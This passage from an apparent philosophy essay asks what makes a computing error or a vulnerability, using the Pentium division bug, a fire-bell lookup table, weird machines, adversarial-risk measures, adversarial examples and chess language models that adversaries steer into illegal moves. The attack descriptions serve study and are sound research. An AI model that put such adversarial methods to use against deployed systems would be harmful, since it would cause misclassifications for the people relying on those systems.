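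But Turing's distinction doesn't settle whether the Pentium *computed* wrongly, because a machine can produce a false output either by computing badly or by correctly computing the wrong function.

### The debate about miscomputation

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) argues that a good theory of computation must explain how a physical system can miscompute, since programmers and engineers spend much of their time trying to prevent computing mistakes. He defines miscomputation much as machine-learning researchers define error. A machine miscomputes if it is computing a function f on an input i and its output is not f(i). The machine doesn't have to represent anything to miscompute, so it can sort strings wrongly even if the strings have no meaning.

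Piccinini treats lookup tables as a borderline case of computing and thinks we may have to stipulate whether they really compute. This matters for the fire bell, which is little more than a table, but not for the Pentium, which is clearly a computer and uses its table as one component.

Piccinini's examples of miscomputation include hardware failures, design mistakes, programming errors and the build-up of rounding errors. Design mistakes don't easily fit the definition. Piccinini describes a badly designed machine as one that "does not in fact compute the function it was intended to compute", but by the definition, a machine has to be computing f to miscompute it. So the Pentium can have miscomputed division only if it was computing division, and we need to know what made division the function it was computing, since its outputs did not always agree with it. Piccinini answers that computing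 division was the machine's purpose, which the previous section called its function.

Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero built on Turing's distinction with a more detailed taxonomy in *Miscomputation* (2013). They say a system miscomputes when it fails to achieve the purpose it was designed for. But they hold that the system itself can make only errors of functioning, and that errors of design belong to the people responsible. On this view, a Pentium that divides incorrectly because of a design flaw miscomputes, but Intel made the error.

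In 2014, Dewhurst argued that a machine in working order can't fail to implement the program it has been given, whatever the programmer wanted. The machine transforms strings of digits by the rules built into it and has no access to anybody's intentions, so it computes correctly even when the program is bad. Dewhurst still thought then that a broken component could make a machine miscompute, but had abandoned that view by 2020.

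The later argument relies on examples such as an AND gate that adds two input voltages, each either 0 or 5 volts, and gives a high output if the total is above 7 volts. If damage lowers the threshold to 3 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate now computes OR. It still compares a total with a threshold, as its structure makes it do. Dewhurst concludes that the gate has malfunctioned as hardware but computes its new function correctly. The same reasoning applies to malicious software. A virus may ruin a computer for its owner while the computer does exactly what the virus writer wanted.

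This argument is less convincing for faults that come and go. The defective 386 could give different products for the same two numbers, depending on how warm it was. Dewhurst could reply that the temperature had become another input to the chip's rule. But if we can add inputs afterwards, almost anything a chip does follows some rule, and saying that the chip followed its rule correctly tells us very little. Dewhurst could instead say that the chip had stopped computing, but it was still taking in pairs of numbers and usually giving their products.

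Tucker's distinction between structure and external norms lets us say, as we ordinarily do, that a machine computed one thing and ought to have computed another. The system's own structure fixes its behaviour (*narrowly*, in philosophers' terms), while factors outside it fix its norms (*widely*), and the system miscomputes when the two don't match. If a designer means to build a machine that responds differently to three ranges of voltage, but builds one that responds to only two, the machine miscomputes. Tucker adds that if people want different things from a machine, it may miscompute by one norm and not by another.

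According to Tucker, theories that start from a machine's purpose have trouble describing what a broken machine is doing. Suppose a gate should treat anything up to 3 volts as 0 and anything above 5 volts as 1. After damage, it treats everything up to 6 volts alike. It then receives two 6-volt inputs and outputs 3 volts. If we use the intended ranges, we have to say it received two 1s and gave a 0. But the gate no longer responds differently to 6 volts and 3 volts, so that description relies on a distinction the gate doesn't make. Tucker would say that it received two 0s and gave a 0, and that its mistake was to group the voltages wrongly.

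Tucker's theory also has problems. It implies that solar systems compute something. Tucker accepts this, but offers a variant for those who can't, in which a system must have the purpose of computing but its structure determines which function it computes. The theory also has trouble with badly damaged lookup tables, because Tucker denies that a system is computing if its inputs make no difference to its outputs. If a fault set every entry in the fire bell table to 0, the bell would stay silent whatever signals the sensors sent, so the system would apparently not be computing and therefore not miscomputing. Yet it does miscompute when only one row of the table is changed. One could reply that the inputs still determine which cell the chip reads, but the output would be the same whichever cell it read.

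The accounts differ on what to say about the Pentium, and also on what to say about a Pentium with a good table that radiation has damaged:

| Account | Pentium with the faulty table Intel gave it | Pentium with a good table, after a particle strike changes an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Piccinini | Miscomputes because of a design mistake | Miscomputes because of a hardware failure |
| Fresco and Primiero | Miscomputes, but the error is Intel's | Miscomputes, and the error is the chip's |
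| Dewhurst in 2014 | Computes correctly | Miscomputes |
| Dewhurst in 2020 | Computes correctly | Computes correctly, with damaged hardware |
| Tucker | Miscomputes, because it should compute division | Miscomputes, because it should compute division |

Other theories hold that computing always involves representation. On Colombo's definition in *(Mis)computation in Computational Psychiatry*, a system miscomputes if it fails to do what it ought to do, and the meanings we can justifiably give its states determine both what it does and what it ought to do. Dewhurst concedes that such theories could count some misrepresentations as miscomputations, especially when broken hardware causes them. The Pentium's hardware wasn't broken, but its digits stood for a quotient and misrepresented it, so Colombo's definition still seems to cover the error.

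This disagreement is partly about how to use the word "compute". Dewhurst accepts talk of miscomputation but wants to stop it from misleading us, and points out that a programming error and a broken gate need different repairs. All of these philosophers could agree that the Pentium gave a false quotient because its table had wrong entries. None of them requires the chip to represent its own table or to be able to detect that a quotient was false.

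### When the specification is wrong

The two explanations of the Pentium fault differ on where the mistake occurred. Intel's designers had to turn the requirement to divide correctly into a rule for filling in the table, use the rule to produce the table, and put the table into the chip. According to Intel, the rule and the table were correct and the mistake came in the last step. According to Shirriff, the rule was wrong and the table and the chip both matched it, so comparing the chip with the rule would not have revealed the mistake.

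*The Limits of Correctness* (1985), by the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, begins with a false alarm in October 1960, when an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up the rising moon. A proof that the station's program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm if the people who wrote the specification had forgotten about the moon. Smith argued that such proofs show only that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. They can't show that the specification is right about the world.

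Pratt draws a different lesson from the Pentium: engineers should not trust hand-checked proofs, because these are unreliable but feel reassuring. That is good advice, but Smith's point applies to computer-checked proofs too. If Shirriff is right, a computer-checked proof that the table followed Intel's rule would have succeeded. To find the mistake, the engineers would have had to try to prove that the table always led to the right quotient.

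We can therefore judge a table by a rule, the rule by a description of division, and that description by what people need. Arithmetic determines the quotient of 4195835 and 3145727, but people decided how close to it a computer has to come. No chip can give the quotient exactly, because its digits go on forever in both decimal and binary. In an introduction to Coe's article, Andrew Schulman did the same division on a cheap pocket calculator and got 1.3338204. Multiplying that by 3145727 gave 4195834.8, which is 0.2 too low. This isn't a mistake for a calculator that shows eight digits, but it would be a serious one for a Pentium, because the standard the chip was supposed to follow requires a result to be accurate to the last bit.

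### One network, several answers

Rounding can make it unclear whether anything has gone wrong. Neural networks compute mostly by multiplying large grids of numbers, using specialised software libraries. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) looked for Chimera examples, their term for pictures that the same network classifies differently depending on the library. They tested six widely used libraries, including ones from Intel, Apple and Nvidia.

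The libraries disagree because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it works from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real libraries keep many more digits, but they also add far more numbers, and each uses an order suited to particular hardware.

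This difference rarely matters unless a picture is very close to the border between two categories. Möller and colleagues constructed such pictures. One of their networks sorts photographs into many categories and classified 84.2% of its ordinary test pictures correctly. For most pairs of libraries, 27% to 44% of attempts produced a picture that this network classified differently under the two libraries. For pairs that included one particular library, essentially every attempt succeeded. The pictures were ordinary 8-bit images, so somebody could save one and send it to a real system.

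Suppose, in the simple example, that a network answers "boat" if the total is more than 100 and "car" otherwise. One library gives "car" and the other "boat". Suppose also that the picture shows a car, and that the developer tested the network only with the first library. Which answer is the error depends on the standard:

| Standard | "Car" (left to right) | "Boat" (small numbers first) |
|---|---|---|
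| The specification for the libraries | allowed | allowed |
| Exact arithmetic with the network's numbers | error | correct |
| What the picture shows | correct | error |
| The version that the developer tested | correct | error |

The first row reflects the specification that all these libraries follow, which allows any method whose results are "close enough" to those of the usual textbook algorithms. It doesn't require a particular order of addition. As long as both totals are close enough, neither library has computed wrongly.

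Exact arithmetic doesn't favour any library, but it describes a network that nobody runs. The exact total is 100.8, so by this standard the network should output "boat". But the developer trained and tested the network with rounding, and if it is any good at recognising cars, it is good at it with rounding. Proofs about networks often assume exact arithmetic, and Möller and colleagues mention earlier work in which rounding made it possible to break such guarantees. Smith's warning applies here too, since a proof about the exact network needn't hold for the one that is running.

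The philosophical accounts don't establish which of these standards applies. For Dewhurst, each installation computes correctly because it follows its own structure. Piccinini counts accumulated rounding errors as miscomputation, but this requires a function that the network was supposed to compute, which could be either the exact version or the tested version. Tucker can say that the installation answering "boat" miscomputes by the developer's norm but not by the norm of exact arithmetic.

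Only the third row matters to someone who just wants to know what is in the picture. By that standard, if three libraries give three different answers, at least two are wrong. A developer who needs a network to behave the same way on a server and on a phone needs a different standard, and can set one by choosing a library as the reference. If the server's library is the reference, the phone's answer is an error whenever the two disagree, even when the phone identifies the picture correctly.

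## What makes a flaw a vulnerability

Pictures that two software libraries classify differently are so rare that Möller and colleagues had to construct them. Most developers could ignore such pictures if inputs arrived only by chance, but an adversary can choose the input. Suppose all three of the fire bell's sensors report smoke and then one fails. With the changed table, the bell stops only if the first sensor fails, which happens one time in three if failures are random. An arsonist who knows the table can stop the bell every time by disabling the first sensor.

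We need to know what the bell should do and what the arsonist can do before we can call the entry for 011 a vulnerability. Researchers in software security, machine learning and game theory define weaknesses differently, but all their definitions rely on a standard and an adversary. None requires the system to represent itself.

### The machine the programmer intended

Security researchers have found it hard to say exactly what a bug is. Dullien argues in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that we can't define a flaw in software without considering what a bug-free version would have been.

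Dullien calls that bug-free version the intended finite-state machine. This idealised machine has a fixed set of states and moves between them in response to inputs, exactly as the developer wanted. The developer writes the actual program to imitate it on a general-purpose computer. In Dullien's example, the intended machine is a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns the matching secret and deletes the pair. Each possible collection of stored pairs is a different state of the machine.

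The computer running the server has many more states than this. Dullien divides them into three groups:

| State of the computer | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sane | It represents a state of the intended machine | The memory holds three complete pairs with different passwords |
| Transitory | The computer is between two sane states and will reach the intended one, whatever input arrives, before it outputs anything | The program has stored a new password but not yet the secret that goes with it |
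| Weird | Any other state | The memory holds the same password twice, with different secrets |

The last example is weird only because of what the developer intended. A server meant to keep several secrets under one password could be in that state every day. Programming mistakes, hardware faults and copying errors can all cause weird states. For example, if a particle strike makes a chip that should hold the fire bell's majority table give 0 for 011, the chip is in a weird state, because the intended machine has no state with that output for 011. An analyst classifies a state using a mapping from the computer's states to those of the intended machine. The server doesn't have to contain that mapping or any other description of itself.

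A weird state is a malfunction, but as Dullien writes, "Not every malfunction of a program has security implications". The specification also has to include security properties, which are statements about the sequences of states, inputs and outputs that the intended machine allows. For the server, the property is that nobody can do better than guessing passwords. There are 2³² possible passwords, so an attacker who sends a million messages should have at most about one chance in 4,300 of obtaining someone else's secret. Exploitation means getting the computer into a weird state and then choosing further inputs that violate a security property.

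For the fire bell, suppose that one chip wrongly gives 0 for 011, and another wrongly gives 1 for 100. If the security property is that nobody who controls a single sensor can silence the bell while the other two report smoke, only the first chip violates it. The second chip's error can cause a false alarm, but it doesn't help an arsonist. If the owners are worried about a thief who wants to empty the building, they need a different property, that nobody can ring the bell with one sensor. Only the second chip is vulnerable under that property.

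Dullien also wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the pairs in a simple array, and the other keeps them in linked lists, where each item stores the location of the next. Without faults, both imitate the same intended machine, so they give the same outputs for the same sequence of inputs. He then considered an attacker who can change one bit of memory, once, outside a few protected cells. He proved that this gives the attacker no significant advantage against the array version but lets the attacker extract a secret from the linked-list version. Someone who knew only the specification and the mapping from inputs to outputs could not tell which server was safer. Comparing a mapping with a standard can reveal a wrong entry, but not a vulnerability that depends on how the device produces the mapping.

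This framework doesn't cover the intact fire bell that an intruder can silence by reaching two sensors, because the mistake is in the specification and the chip never enters a weird state. Dullien acknowledges that programmers often work from incomplete specifications or none at all. The line between sane and weird states then depends on someone's judgement about what the developer would have wanted.

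A system that can detect its own faults may be safer. Dullien recommends defences that detect corrupted states and shut the program down quickly. But a program without such defences still counts as exploitable, and is usually easier to exploit.

### Three ways to define an attack on a classifier

MITRE's *CWE-1039*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers systems that recognise things such as images or speech. A system has this weakness if it "does not properly detect or handle" inputs that somebody has altered to make it recognise "a different, incorrect concept". The entry therefore assumes a standard of correctness and requires somebody to alter the input, but it doesn't mention a self-model. It also counts failure to detect tampering as part of the weakness, so a system that could never detect tampering is not exempt.

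The entry doesn't say how to decide whether an answer is incorrect. Diochnos and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers were using three different tests. Let x be the original input and x′ an altered version of it. As before, h is the classifier's mapping and c is the ground truth. The tests compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with three different things:

- **Prediction change:** h(x′) ≠ h(x). The answer differs from the classifier's answer on the original input.
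- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct answer for the original input.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the correct answer for the altered input.

Each test defines a kind of adversarial risk, which is the probability that a randomly chosen x has some x′ within distance r, possibly x itself, that passes the test.

Suppose the fire bell's table is perfect, with the majority value as the ground truth. Let the distance be the number of bits that differ, let r be 1, and let all eight inputs be equally likely. For the input 001, the table gives 0. If the adversary flips the middle bit, the input becomes 011 and the table gives 1. This attack passes the first two tests because the answer has changed and differs from the correct answer for 001. It fails the error-region test because 1 is the correct answer for 011. An adversary can do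 the same with every input except 000 and 111, where flipping one bit leaves the majority unchanged. The first two risks are therefore each 6/8, and the error-region risk is 0.

Now take a useless table that always gives 0. Its answer never changes, so its prediction-change risk is 0. It is wrong about the original input whenever the majority is 1, which gives a corrupted-instance risk of 4/8. For the error-region test, the adversary needs to reach an input whose majority is 1. This is possible from every input except 000, so the risk is 7/8. The damaged table, with its single wrong entry for 011, gives a third set of values:

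| Table | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect majority table | 6/8 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 4/8 | 7/8 |
| Majority, but 0 for 011 | 7/8 | 7/8 | 4/8 |

The damaged table is wrong on one of its eight inputs, but an adversary who can flip one bit of the input can get the wrong answer starting from half of them.

Prediction change is the only one of the three tests that doesn't need a ground truth. It flags the perfect table but not the useless one. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) raise the same objection, that trivial networks can pass this test by always giving the same wrong answer. The test also counts an attack as successful when it corrects an answer. For example, flipping the first bit of 011 changes the damaged table's answer from wrong to right.

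Prediction change still depends partly on outside standards, because somebody has to decide which inputs are close together. If the adversary could reach only the first sensor, the perfect table's prediction-change risk would be 4/8 instead of 6/8. And we have a reason to object to a changed answer only if we think nearby inputs should get the same answer.

That is often a reasonable assumption. Diochnos and colleagues point out that the three tests agree if the classifier is right about the original inputs and small alterations don't change the correct answer. Suppose the fire bell's sensors always agree until someone tampers with them, so the original input is either 000 or 111, and that the two are equally likely. Flipping one bit no longer changes the majority. All three risks are then 0 for the perfect table and 1/2 for the damaged one. Photographs often seem to meet both conditions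 because people can't see the alterations, so the differences between the tests are easy to overlook.

When the tests disagree, researchers have to choose between them. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region test because it guarantees that the classifier gets the altered input wrong. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) note in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the corrupted-instance test doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues use the corrupted-instance test anyway, because researchers usually have no correct labels for altered inputs, so they can't measure error-region risk.

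Which test fits can also depend on the system's purpose. If a fire sets off all three sensors and an intruder then blocks two of them, the intact table correctly reports that most sensors now show no smoke. Under the error-region test, with majority as the ground truth, this output is not an error. But the owners wanted to know what the sensors would have reported without the tampering, so the corrupted-instance test suits them better.

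The choice of measure can make a large difference. Suppose a bank's rule flags a payment as fraudulent only if it shows all 20 warning signs, when two of those signs are enough. Suppose also that each sign is independently present in half of all payments. By the formulas Diochnos and colleagues prove for such rules, an adversary has to change about 10 signs on average to change the rule's answer, but no more than three on average to reach a payment that the rule gets wrong. The rule looks robust by the first measure because it almost never flags anything.

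Diochnos and colleagues also used the error-region test to prove a result about all classifiers. If the inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an adversary who can change about 117 bits of each string can make it wrong on at least 50%. Changing 234 bits raises that to 99%. This is possible because, with so many bits, most strings are fairly close to some member of any set that contains 1% of them. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved similar results for many other kinds of input.

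These proofs use only the classifier's final answers, so they apply equally to a lookup table and to a program that monitors itself. Their conclusion need not hold for a classifier that makes no errors, or few enough. The proofs show that a misclassified input exists nearby, but an adversary might not be able to find it in practice. They also don't establish that real photographs are distributed as the theorems require, which Mahloujifar and colleagues left for later work.

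### A player who always chooses rock

Game theorists measure a related weakness, called exploitability, by how much a player can lose. Suppose someone always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. An opponent who knows this can choose paper and win every round. A player who chooses each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. The first player's exploitability is the difference between breaking even and losing every round, which is 1 per round.

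In general, if v is the average result that optimal play guarantees, and u(s, t) is the average result of strategy s against an opponent's strategy t, then

exploitability of s = v − min over t of u(s, t)

A player who chooses rock half the time and splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors is less exploitable. The best reply is still paper every time, which wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. This player's exploitability is therefore 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.

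Exploitability depends on what a knowledgeable opponent could do, even if no such opponent ever appears. Someone who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors is exploitable, though they may have won every round so far against a child who likes scissors. A bettor with incoherent prices, by contrast, can be certain to lose whatever happens next. Whether always choosing rock is a flaw depends on the rules of the game. If both players scored a point whenever their choices matched, it would help them both.

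This definition assumes that the opponent knows the player's strategy, but it doesn't require the player to know it. A card with "rock" printed on it is as exploitable as a person who has thought hard about the game and always chooses rock. A larger table that lists a single move for each sequence of earlier rounds would be just as exploitable, because an opponent with a copy could work out every move in advance. To avoid this, the table has to store probabilities, and the device that uses it needs a source of random numbers.

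*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), by Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta, describes a table of this kind. Their strategy, Cepheus, plays a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. For each situation in which a player has to act, it gives the probabilities of folding, calling and raising. The game has about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ such situations, though many are equivalent because the suits are interchangeable. The researchers calculated that an opponent who knew the strategy and played perfectly against it would win an average of 0.000986 big blinds per game, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. They considered the game essentially solved because a lifetime of play would be too short to show with confidence that Cepheus was less than perfect.

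Cepheus doesn't adapt to its opponent or keep a description of its own habits. It is hard to exploit because of the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. It is still very slightly exploitable, and the researchers could calculate by how much without considering whether it represented its own weaknesses.

### Are adversarial examples errors?

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the difference. A neural network classified the altered photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a classifier gives an unwanted answer. Most people would say the network made a mistake. For several years, researchers generally treated such answers as flukes of training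 or of high-dimensional geometry.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network may be relying on good evidence. They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image, such as a score for how furry it looks. For two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it tends to point to the right label. A useful feature is robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the worst small change to each image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not, and people may be unable to see the non-robust ones.

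To test whether such features exist, the researchers started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly so that a network put it in a different category, then relabelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures, nearly all of which looked mislabelled to a human, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

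| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered pictures, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered pictures, with each category always given the same new label | 43.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last row is especially striking because what the pictures visibly showed was consistently paired with the wrong label. If the new network had learned to call things that look like dogs "cats", it would have mislabelled ordinary photographs of dogs. It must have learned something from the alterations that also helps to identify real cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon", because they depend on which changes people regard as small.

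This is good evidence that the networks are not just responding to noise, but it doesn't follow that "gibbon" was correct. A bank clerk who identifies customers by their signatures is using useful evidence, and may have learned to use it well, but will still identify the wrong person if a forger copies a signature. The experiment suggests that the networks make their mistake by relying on features that are informative in ordinary photographs but easy to fake. It doesn't change the standard for a correct answer, which still comes from people who want to know which animal is in the picture.

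Buckner accepted the experimental results but objected to dividing everything a network detects into signal and noise. A third possibility is an artifact, a pattern that comes partly from the way a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, shows where the light was but isn't an object in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest on his cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. He had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so they were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but we wouldn't call them a feature of the forest.

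Useful features that people can't see might be artifacts of this sort, or they might be real. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most humans can't. Buckner suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same feature, and whether changing the feature has the effects we would expect if it were real. Whether an artifact is unwanted also depends on people's purposes. Photographers usually try to avoid lens flares, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with them.

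Buckner goes further and says there is usually no ground truth about what adversarial images "really" depict, because researchers make them only to produce disagreement between people and networks. This is convincing for images that researchers generate from scratch, which often look like nothing in particular. It is less convincing for the panda image, which is an altered photograph of a panda. It doesn't fit altered road signs at all, because a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign. A car that treats it as a yield sign has made an error by the standard of traffic law, whatever feature its network detected.

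Later work suggests that adversarial examples don't all have the same cause. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates examples that exploit useful features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network. The researchers attacked one network, then showed the successful examples to four others they had trained the same way from different random starting points. An alteration that adds evidence for another category should also affect the other four networks, so the researchers classed an example as close to a pure bug when those networks' answers barely moved. The table uses one of their cut-offs, a shift of less than a tenth of the normal difference between pictures from the two categories.

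| Largest change to any colour value | Successful examples that barely affected the other networks |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

The smallest alterations therefore mostly exploited quirks of one network, and larger ones exploited something all the networks had learned. The researchers also made examples designed not to fool the other networks. After a random flip, crop, small rotation or change of colour, about 86% of these went back to the correct category, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong category 95% of the time. Crawford and colleagues think the two types probably lie on a spectrum.

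Comparing networks helps to show where a mistake came from. An adversarial bug is specific to one network, so we can find it by comparing that network's answer with the others'. When all five networks give the same unwanted answer, comparing them doesn't reveal the problem, because they share whatever produced it. Networks can agree and still be wrong, so someone still needs to look at the picture or know where it came from.

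Researchers still dispute whether the features are real. Ilyas and colleagues had also filtered a set of photographs to keep mainly robust features, and found that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network withstood only 2.0% of attacks of size 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network given adversarial training, which uses altered pictures with the correct labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had questioned whether noise-like features could be as useful as natural ones, and according to Crawford and colleagues, it took this gap as a sign that robust features alone don't make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues' own tests suggest instead that the network had again found non-robust features in the filtered photographs. If so, it is hard to separate the features people use from the ones they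 can't see, even in pictures prepared for that purpose.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted and propose that superposition inside the network causes them. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if their representations overlap, but each active feature then produces weak false signals for others. The total stays small in an ordinary picture because few features are active, but an adversary can activate many features slightly at once. If 50 of them each add a false signal of 0.02 to the same feature, the total is 1.

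Gorton and Lewis tested this in tiny networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly and found the same effect.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this explanation with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used similar tiny networks but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with the weak ones standing in for non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network stopped representing exactly those 70 at all four settings tested. At two of those settings, a network with ordinary training kept all 100. The experiment shows how adversarial training could reduce overlap by leaving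 fewer features to represent. But the weak features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so small alterations could easily outweigh them, and it is unclear how well they stand in for the features of real photographs.

A complete explanation of this kind might let us predict, neuron by neuron, that the network will answer "gibbon", but it would not settle whether adversarial examples are errors. The circuit diagram of the eight-bit adder had the same limitation.

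### Chess models that make illegal moves

Chess leaves little room for argument about ground truth, because the rules determine which moves are legal in every position. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small language models on written records of chess games, using six collections of games and four training methods. They call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves that doesn't end the game.

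The models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on test games. Balogh and Jelasity then had adversaries play White against each model, starting from 1,000 openings. An adversary made only legal moves and won if the model replied with an illegal one. The most effective adversary chose the move after which the model would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply.

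None of the 24 models was sound. The figures for one of them, which had learned to predict the next move from 10 million games of random legal moves, show how much depends on the adversary:

| How White chose its moves | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The legal move that the model itself thought most likely | 17.2% |
| A random legal move | 67.3% |
| The move most likely to lead to an illegal reply | 97.2% |

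The model and the rules were the same in all three rows. A high rate of legal moves on test games is an average over the positions that arise in those games, and an adversary can steer play towards other positions.

A model trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer, with the strongest adversary succeeding in fewer than 40% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the model was staying close to familiar positions because it had learned to predict moves that were good as well as legal. When they started new games with 30 random legal moves by each side, the adversary's success rate rose to 86%.

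The study was meant to find out whether the models had learned the rules of chess, and for that purpose an illegal move is an error. A player who wanted a chess opponent would judge it the same way. The researchers trained half of the 24 models to predict the full range of legal moves at each point, and those models still made illegal moves. They trained six others only to predict the next move in recorded games. Someone might object that nobody asked those six to obey the rules, but the recorded games were all legal.

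To test whether the models kept track of the board, the researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the positions of the pieces from each model's internal activity. If a model used that information to choose its moves, an adversary that made the probe's reading less accurate should have caused many illegal moves. This adversary was often weak, and sometimes did worse than letting the model choose White's moves. Training a model to represent the board explicitly also made almost no difference to its soundness.

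When this adversary succeeded against the models trained on human games, between 81% and 98% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board as the probe read it. The model usually contained the information needed to reject those moves, but made them anyway. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board positions the probes extracted had no causal role in choosing the next move. That finding may help explain the illegal moves, but the researchers had already identified them by checking the rules of chess.

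## Whether only a system that can detect its errors can err

Mark Bickhard holds that a system can be wrong about the world only if it could itself detect the error, and he calls such errors system-detectable. He would therefore say that the chess models' illegal moves are errors only for the people who check them against the rules. If he is right, a bad entry in a lookup table may mislead the people who rely on it, but the entry is not an error for the table itself.

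### Bickhard's argument

Most theories of representation already accept that a representation must be capable of being false. Bickhard (1999), in *Interaction and Representation*, strengthens this requirement. We can set out his argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system represents something for itself, the representation must be true or false for that system, not only for somebody watching it.
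2. A representation can be false for a system only if the system could register that it is false.
3. A system that merely turns inputs into outputs cannot register this.
4. Such a system therefore represents nothing for itself, and any misrepresentation in it exists only for an observer.

A system that represents something "for itself" has roughly what Fodor called original intentionality. In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard (1993) argues that the symbols in a computer get their meaning from users and designers, as the dots and dashes of Morse code get theirs from letters. He thinks scientists also assign meanings to animals' neural activity without noticing. A biologist sees that certain activity in a frog's nervous system accompanies certain patterns of light, and concludes that the activity encodes the light. But only the biologist knows about both the activity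 and the light. Some systems must represent things for themselves, because if every representation got its meaning from another, there would be no original source of meaning.

The third premise is partly aimed at theories in which a state represents whatever it reliably corresponds to. A correspondence either exists or does not, but we need to distinguish three cases: a true representation, a false one and none at all. *Use and usability* (2026) describes someone whose prism glasses flip what they see, so that they reach left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much statistical information about the scene as anybody else's, so we have no reason to call those states misrepresentations based on the statistics alone.

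Theories based on selection allow for error, since under them a frog's signal is false when it responds to a lead pellet. Bickhard objects that the frog cannot use this standard. It would have to know its evolutionary history, work out from that what the signal is supposed to represent, and compare the result with what is actually in front of it, which is what it needed the signal to find out.

Bickhard is surely right that frogs cannot do this, but the second premise is questionable because "false for the system" has two meanings. It can mean that the falsehood matters to the system, whether or not the system can detect it. For example, if eating pellets harms frogs, a false signal is bad for the frog. Bickhard means that the system itself could respond to the falsehood. The second premise is then nearly true by definition, and the disputed question becomes why a representation must be capable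 of being false in this sense.

His conclusion is also limited to whether a system misrepresents something for itself. Suppose a poison molecule is similar enough to a neurotransmitter to bind to the same receptor and trigger the same activity in a cell. Bickhard, in *The Dynamic Emergence of Representation*, calls this at best a functional error. Something has gone wrong, but the cell has not misrepresented the poison, because it was not representing anything. He could similarly agree that the fire bell malfunctions when it gives 0 for 011, and that its silence misrepresents the building to the owners, who decided what silence means, while still denying that the bell misrepresents anything for itself.

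### An action with an expected result

A frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk can flick out its tongue or jump into the water. To choose, it needs indications of which actions are available and what each would lead to. If those indications had to represent results in the outside world, Bickhard would be using representation to explain representation. He therefore makes the expected results internal. The system has a pointer from each action to the internal states that should follow it, much as a program stores the location of data. After acting, the system either enters one of those states or does not. Either outcome is a fact about the system and can influence what the system does next.

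A modified fire alarm shows how little machinery this takes. Suppose engineers connect the alarm's chip to a sprinkler valve and a gauge that reads the water pressure as high or low. The pressure should drop when the valve opens, so they store an expected reading for each action:

| Chip's output | Valve | Expected pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | low |
| 0 | closed | high |

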